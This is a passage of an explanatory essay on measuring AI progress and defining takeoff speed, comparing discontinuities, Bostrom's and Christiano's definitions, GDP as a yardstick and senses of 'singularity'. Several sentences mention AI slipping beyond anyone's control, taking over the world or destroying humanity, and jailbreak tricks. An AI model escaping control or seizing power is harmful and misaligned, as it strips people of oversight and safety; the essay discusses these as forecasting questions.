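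Some jumps may reflect a sudden decision to spend money more than a sudden advance in technology. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high during the First World War. The previous record was around one mile according to Grace, or about ten according to the figures used to calculate the jump. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so engineers might have been able to build one earlier but had no good reason to.

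Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see that a huge jump was possible. If so, the spending determined only when the jump happened, since its size depended on the physics.

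These problems make it difficult to say how often jumps happen. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had about a 1% chance of one per decade. But this average covers long periods with poor records, and most of the discontinuities found came after 1800.

Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate from a broader set of technologies, judging each from its history instead of fitting a trend. A broader set reduces the bias towards cases that already looked abrupt, but someone who read only the histories of penicillin and the cotton gin might well count both as discontinuities without checking either against a trend. A better estimate would need randomly chosen technologies and measurements for each, but the records for most technologies are too poor for that.

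### Testing AI progress for a jump

The investigation covered two measures of AI, and neither showed a discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, but this is weak evidence either way because the trend was based on two years of progress.

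The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a broader check because it draws on many more tests. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. This is a trend break, since the faster rate persisted.

A jump would be a single model far above that line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 5 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released 4.4 months earlier. At 15 points a year, a 5-point gain takes four months, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. Even at the slower rate from before April 2024, it would have been only about three months early.

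Because AI is improving quickly, ten years is a very demanding threshold for a jump. A model would have to gain more than 150 points at once to pass it, while the best score rose by only about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Astra in September 2026. A sudden gain of 30 points would be dramatic, equal to nearly three-quarters of that rise, but it would be only two years ahead of trend. For AI, stating how many months or years early a jump arrives is therefore more informative than labeling it "moderate" or "large". An index that averages many tests can also hide a jump in one ability.

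A new benchmark has the opposite problem, because its trend is too short. Suppose the best score on a test is 0.4% in March, 0.5% in April and 30% in August. A straight line through the first two scores rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, which makes the August result about 24 years early. An exponential through the same scores grows by 25% a month, which makes it about 14 months early. Two scores are too few to determine which trend is right. Designers also often choose tasks that existing systems fail, so a low starting score may reflect the choice of tasks more than the history of AI.

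As scores rise, the 100% limit makes large discontinuities harder to measure. If the best score is 50% and has been rising by 10 points a year, a perfect score would be only five years ahead of the trend. A system that was twenty years ahead would get the same score as one that was five years ahead.

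## Takeoff, singularity and other words for speed

Most disputes about the speed of AI concern *takeoff*, the passage from one growth regime or level of capability to a much higher one. Takeoff is a longer process than a single advance that comes years ahead of trend. Rostow used the word for countries starting to industrialise, but writers on AI have given it several other meanings. Two people can therefore expect the same events and disagree about whether to call them a slow takeoff or a fast one.

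### Calendar time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by how long a machine takes to go from being roughly as capable as a person to being strongly superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds the intelligence of all humanity put together. AI Impacts lists his three bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks would fall between moderate and fast.

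Bostrom chose the bands according to how much people could do in response. In a slow takeoff, governments could set up new agencies, and engineers could test each system before building a stronger one. A takeoff of several months would leave time for emergency measures but probably not for new institutions. If the takeoff lasted an afternoon, people could rely only on precautions they had already taken.

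*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 forum post, argues for measuring takeoff speed by how much useful safety work people can do during the takeoff, rather than by calendar time. If AI made every safety researcher 100 times as productive, they could do almost two years of work at the old pace in a week. A reader replied that nobody knows how much work is needed, and that people's output can change greatly in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War. Calendar time is the better measure for elections and treaties, because more productive researchers would hardly speed them up.

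Bostrom's starting point is hard to date, because AI surpasses people at some tasks long before it matches them at others. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could do all of them. He thought this period mattered more to the disagreement than Bostrom's.

The choice of start and end can greatly change a forecast of how long takeoff will last, even when one person uses one model. Davidson's forecasts, though now old, are an example. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gave a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks in the world economy to 100%. When he counted only the tasks in AI research, the chance fell to about 30%. He expected AI to automate its own field first, so it would reach 20% there sooner.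 *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his guess that AI would then need another one to twelve months to become superintelligent.

### One project or many

In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved itself might soon be beyond anyone's control. People call this a *hard takeoff* or "foom". Hanson expected many projects to advance together, since they could trade and copy one another's ideas.

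Both expected very fast change, according to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety. The site adds that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce a big enough leap before AI starts improving itself.

Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says this is less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Whichever kind of AI comes first, whether one project could pull ahead depends partly on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a project that is three months ahead of its rivals is only 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the project about 8,000 times as capable, unless its rivals can copy what it has done.

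In 2020 the researcher Matthew Barnett collected about a dozen definitions of takeoff. Most of them differ in how widely the gains are spread, how much calendar time passes, and how far world output departs from its earlier trend. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the spread of the gains, and Bostrom's bands concern calendar time. Barnett's list also includes "no takeoff", the view that growth will never become very high, even after people build powerful AI.

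### Doublings of output

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed the best-known definition based on output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output must grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth about six times as fast as today's.

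The table shows two invented paths for world output. On the slow path, yearly growth climbs from 4% to 100% over ten years and then stays at 100%. On the fast path, output grows by 3% a year until year 13, when it rises tenfold.

| Year | "Slow" takeoff | "Fast" takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 129 | 113 |
| 8 | 315 | 127 |
| 9 | 504 | 130 |
| 10 | 1,008 | 134 |
| 12 | 4,033 | 143 |
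| 13 | 8,066 | 1,426 |

The slow path more than doubles between years 4 and 8, and its first one-year doubling starts in year 9, so it passes Christiano's test. It is also ahead of the fast path at every date after the start. Despite the name, people on the slow path would have less time before AI transformed the economy.

The result depends on the date chosen for the leap. If the fast path made its tenfold leap in year 6, it would then be far ahead of the slow path. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* raises this problem in a footnote and replies that useful early AI would speed up research, so any breakthrough would come sooner. That is a good reason to expect gradual progress to bring a given breakthrough forward, but a world without gradual progress need not wait longer, since its breakthrough might be an easier one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says that in the correct graph,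 the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches its own high point later.

Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and the slightly worse one will have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but denies that they must be nearly as useful. He points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% more slowly. He also notes that chimpanzees have almost no technology, even though their brains are much like ours.

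Christiano replies that AI companies are trying to make useful products, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. The history of inventions gives him some support, since AI Impacts found no large discontinuities in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. But six trends is a small sample, and AI might be unusual. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

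Steady technical progress can also produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while it was still too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. A reply to the post describes a borderline case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. It has already doubled over the four years before that, if human output has also grown a little, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by less than a third in the four years before that, so the takeoff would be fast even though AI output had grown at a constant rate.

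### Replacements for "slow"

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains that people naturally hear "slow takeoff" as a claim that powerful AI is far off. Raemon had long made this mistake and worried that policymakers would make it too. Raemon asked readers to vote on replacements for the term.

Raemon favoured "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The first pair describes the shape of progress, but "sharp" is easy to mishear as "short", and several readers thought "smooth" sounded reassuring, even though smooth progress can still move too quickly for anyone to keep control. "Soft" and "hard" are older terms, but one reader found both pairs too abstract and preferred to ask whether power would be concentrated in one company or country. Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed that question, and it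 is important, but answering it does not settle how long takeoff will last.

"Short" and "long" describe duration plainly, but people already speak of short and long *timelines*, meaning the time from now until powerful AI arrives, and a short takeoff can follow a long timeline. Raemon found the words "continuous" and "discontinuous" too long. A more serious problem is that a mathematically continuous curve can still rise a thousandfold in an afternoon.

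Another reader suggested naming the unit, as in "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff. This avoids the argument over whether six months is slow. But people still have to define when a months-long takeoff starts and ends, as Davidson's changing forecasts show. One commenter would measure from when senior officials recognise what is coming to when AI systems could take over the world. That period matters for planning because governments could act during it, but its length depends on how soon officials recognise the situation as well as on the technology.

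### Four invented histories

The terms are easier to judge in cases where the facts are settled. Each history below covers the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

| History | Length and steps | World output | Bostrom's term | Christiano's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and smooth | Ten months, in forty small steps | Weaker AI has already doubled it over four years | Moderate | Slow |
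| Short and sharp | One weekend, in a single step | Grows 3% a year until that weekend, then doubles within a year | Fast | Fast |
| Long and smooth | Thirty years, in thousands of small steps | Grows 3% a year while laws keep AI out of most workplaces, then doubles in a year when they are repealed | Slow | Fast |
| Long and sharp | Thirty years, with three sudden leaps fifteen years apart | Doubles over four years after the first leap, and in one year after the last | Slow | Slow |

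Bostrom and Christiano agree about the two sharp histories but not the two smooth ones. Neither definition shows whether the AI itself improved gradually. For example, Christiano would use "slow" for both the ten-month history of small steps and the thirty-year history of leaps, because in each case weaker AI had time to make the world richer.

"Smooth" describes both the ten-month and the thirty-year histories of small steps, so it doesn't show how long people would have to respond. "Short" covers both the ten months and the weekend. "Hard" is the least useful, because AISafety.info defines a hard takeoff as both quick and sudden. The ten-month history is only quick and the history of leaps is only sudden, so it is unclear whether either is hard or soft. Phrases such as "a ten-month takeoff in small steps" are longer than any of the proposed terms, but they distinguish all four cases.

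Speed and continuity both affect what people could do. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which discusses the two separately, gives the example of tricks that get round a language model's safeguards. Developers now fix such weaknesses in the next version of the model. If takeoff were fast, they might have to fix them all before releasing a system, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely. In the long history of leaps, developers would have fifteen years to prepare for each leap, but a fix could still fail overnight.

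### Output as a yardstick

Christiano uses output partly as a stand-in for other effects of AI, including military ones. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that output is a poor stand-in. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before output accelerates, because the AI abilities that bring it about might be different and take effect sooner.

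An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might still pay for it. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while a coup or a war can be over sooner. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so nobody could buy what those systems produced.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output did not grow much faster until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift decisively before output accelerates. It is weaker evidence that such a shift could happen within a few years, since the European expansion had taken two centuries. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

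Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures had given warning, the leading AIs were of different kinds, many people were worried about the risks, several projects shared the lead, and the world was already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety than GDP is. But Kokotajlo admits that they lack precise criteria, and two observers could easily disagree about whether enough people were worried.

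The main advantage of GDP is that statistical agencies independent of AI companies publish it using known methods. Comparable figures also go back many decades. Opponents can therefore agree in advance on what would prove them wrong, as Moll and MacAskill did in their bet. An impressive demonstration does not change GDP unless people spend money as a result. If the dispute is about explosive economic growth, GDP measures the disputed quantity directly rather than serving as a stand-in.

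GDP is much less useful as a warning. Christiano's test can't be settled until output has doubled, over either four years or one, and by then much of the change has already happened. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until a powerful AI abruptly destroys humanity, in which case GDP would give no warning. Steady growth is therefore consistent with both his view and the view that AI will never matter much.

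In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research. Such measures could change long before GDP does. But AI companies hold most of the data, and the report acknowledges that competition may make them reluctant to share it.

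Christiano's test also becomes harder to pass if powerful AI arrives soon. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American growth is 15.4% a year at the start of 2030, below the 19% average needed to double output in four years. If superintelligence arrived around then and quickly doubled world output, the takeoff would probably count as fast, even if AI had improved smoothly.

### Three senses of "singularity"

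People also use "singularity" for very different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three, and gave each a modest version and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the idea that technology helps people make more technology, so the past century is a poor guide to the next. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky associates this idea with Ray Kurzweil. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so this kind of singularity usually isn't a mathematical one.

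The *event horizon* is a limit to prediction, named after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own. Similarly, someone would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The comparison is flawed, because a poor player who cannot predict the moves can still predict who will win. This sense of "singularity" does not require a growth curve, since a single machine that never improved could make the future just as hard to foresee. A mathematical singularity, by contrast, can be predictable, as with a hyperbola, whose equation gives its height at every moment before the asymptote.

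The third sense is Good's *intelligence explosion*. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. That alone does not produce an asymptote. If each improvement led to 1.1 others and every round took a month, the number of new improvements would grow exponentially, by 10% a month or about threefold a year. Ord proved that growth reaches an asymptote only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite.

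Yudkowsky observes that the modest versions support one another but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman AI will not change the trend, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. The forecast also contradicts the event horizon, because it covers a period that is supposed to be unpredictable. In an older definition, "singularity" meant the moment when technology develops fastest, just before progress starts to slow. That moment is close to the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth is finite. AISafety.info reports that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word.

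### A century in a decade

Some writers avoid both terms and compare future progress with past progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. This phrase is easier to picture than a growth rate, but it is vague unless the writer explains how progress is measured.

| What counts as progress | Change over a century | Yearly growth if it takes a decade |
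|---|---|---|
| Productivity that normally grows 1% a year | 2.7 times | 10% |
| Income per person that normally grows 2% a year | 7.2 times | 22% |
| Efficiency of British lamps, 1900–2000 | 70 times | 53% |

A century of growth in productivity or income within a decade would fall short of Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth, at least if the population did not also grow quickly. A century of progress in lamps within a decade would be well above 30%. An average over many technologies could also hide large differences, such as several centuries of progress in software and only fifteen years' worth in medicine.

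If we count research instead of results, the effort needed to fit a century into a decade depends heavily on which century we mean. Suppose the amount of research done each year has been growing by 4% and continues to. The past century's research would equal about 25 years of work at today's level, so doing it in a decade would take about 2.5 times as much research per year as now. The next century's research would equal about 1,240 years of work at today's level, so doing that in a decade would take about 124 times as much. These figures don't measure discoveries, because ideas may become harder to find and researchers may duplicate one another's work.

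Some work also has to happen in sequence. If each drug trial takes five years and is designed using the results of the one before, twenty trials fit in a century but only two in a decade. Running a hundred trials at once would not give researchers the same chance to learn from mistakes.

The meaning also depends on whether the century includes the spread of inventions or only their discovery. Between 1925 and 2025, people in many countries got electric light, antibiotics and telephones, most of which already existed or appeared early in the period. If laboratories made a century's worth of discoveries by 2036 but hospitals and builders adopted them at the usual pace, daily life would change much less than the phrase suggests. If adoption sped up equally, a government would have to deal with forty years of change in a four-year term.
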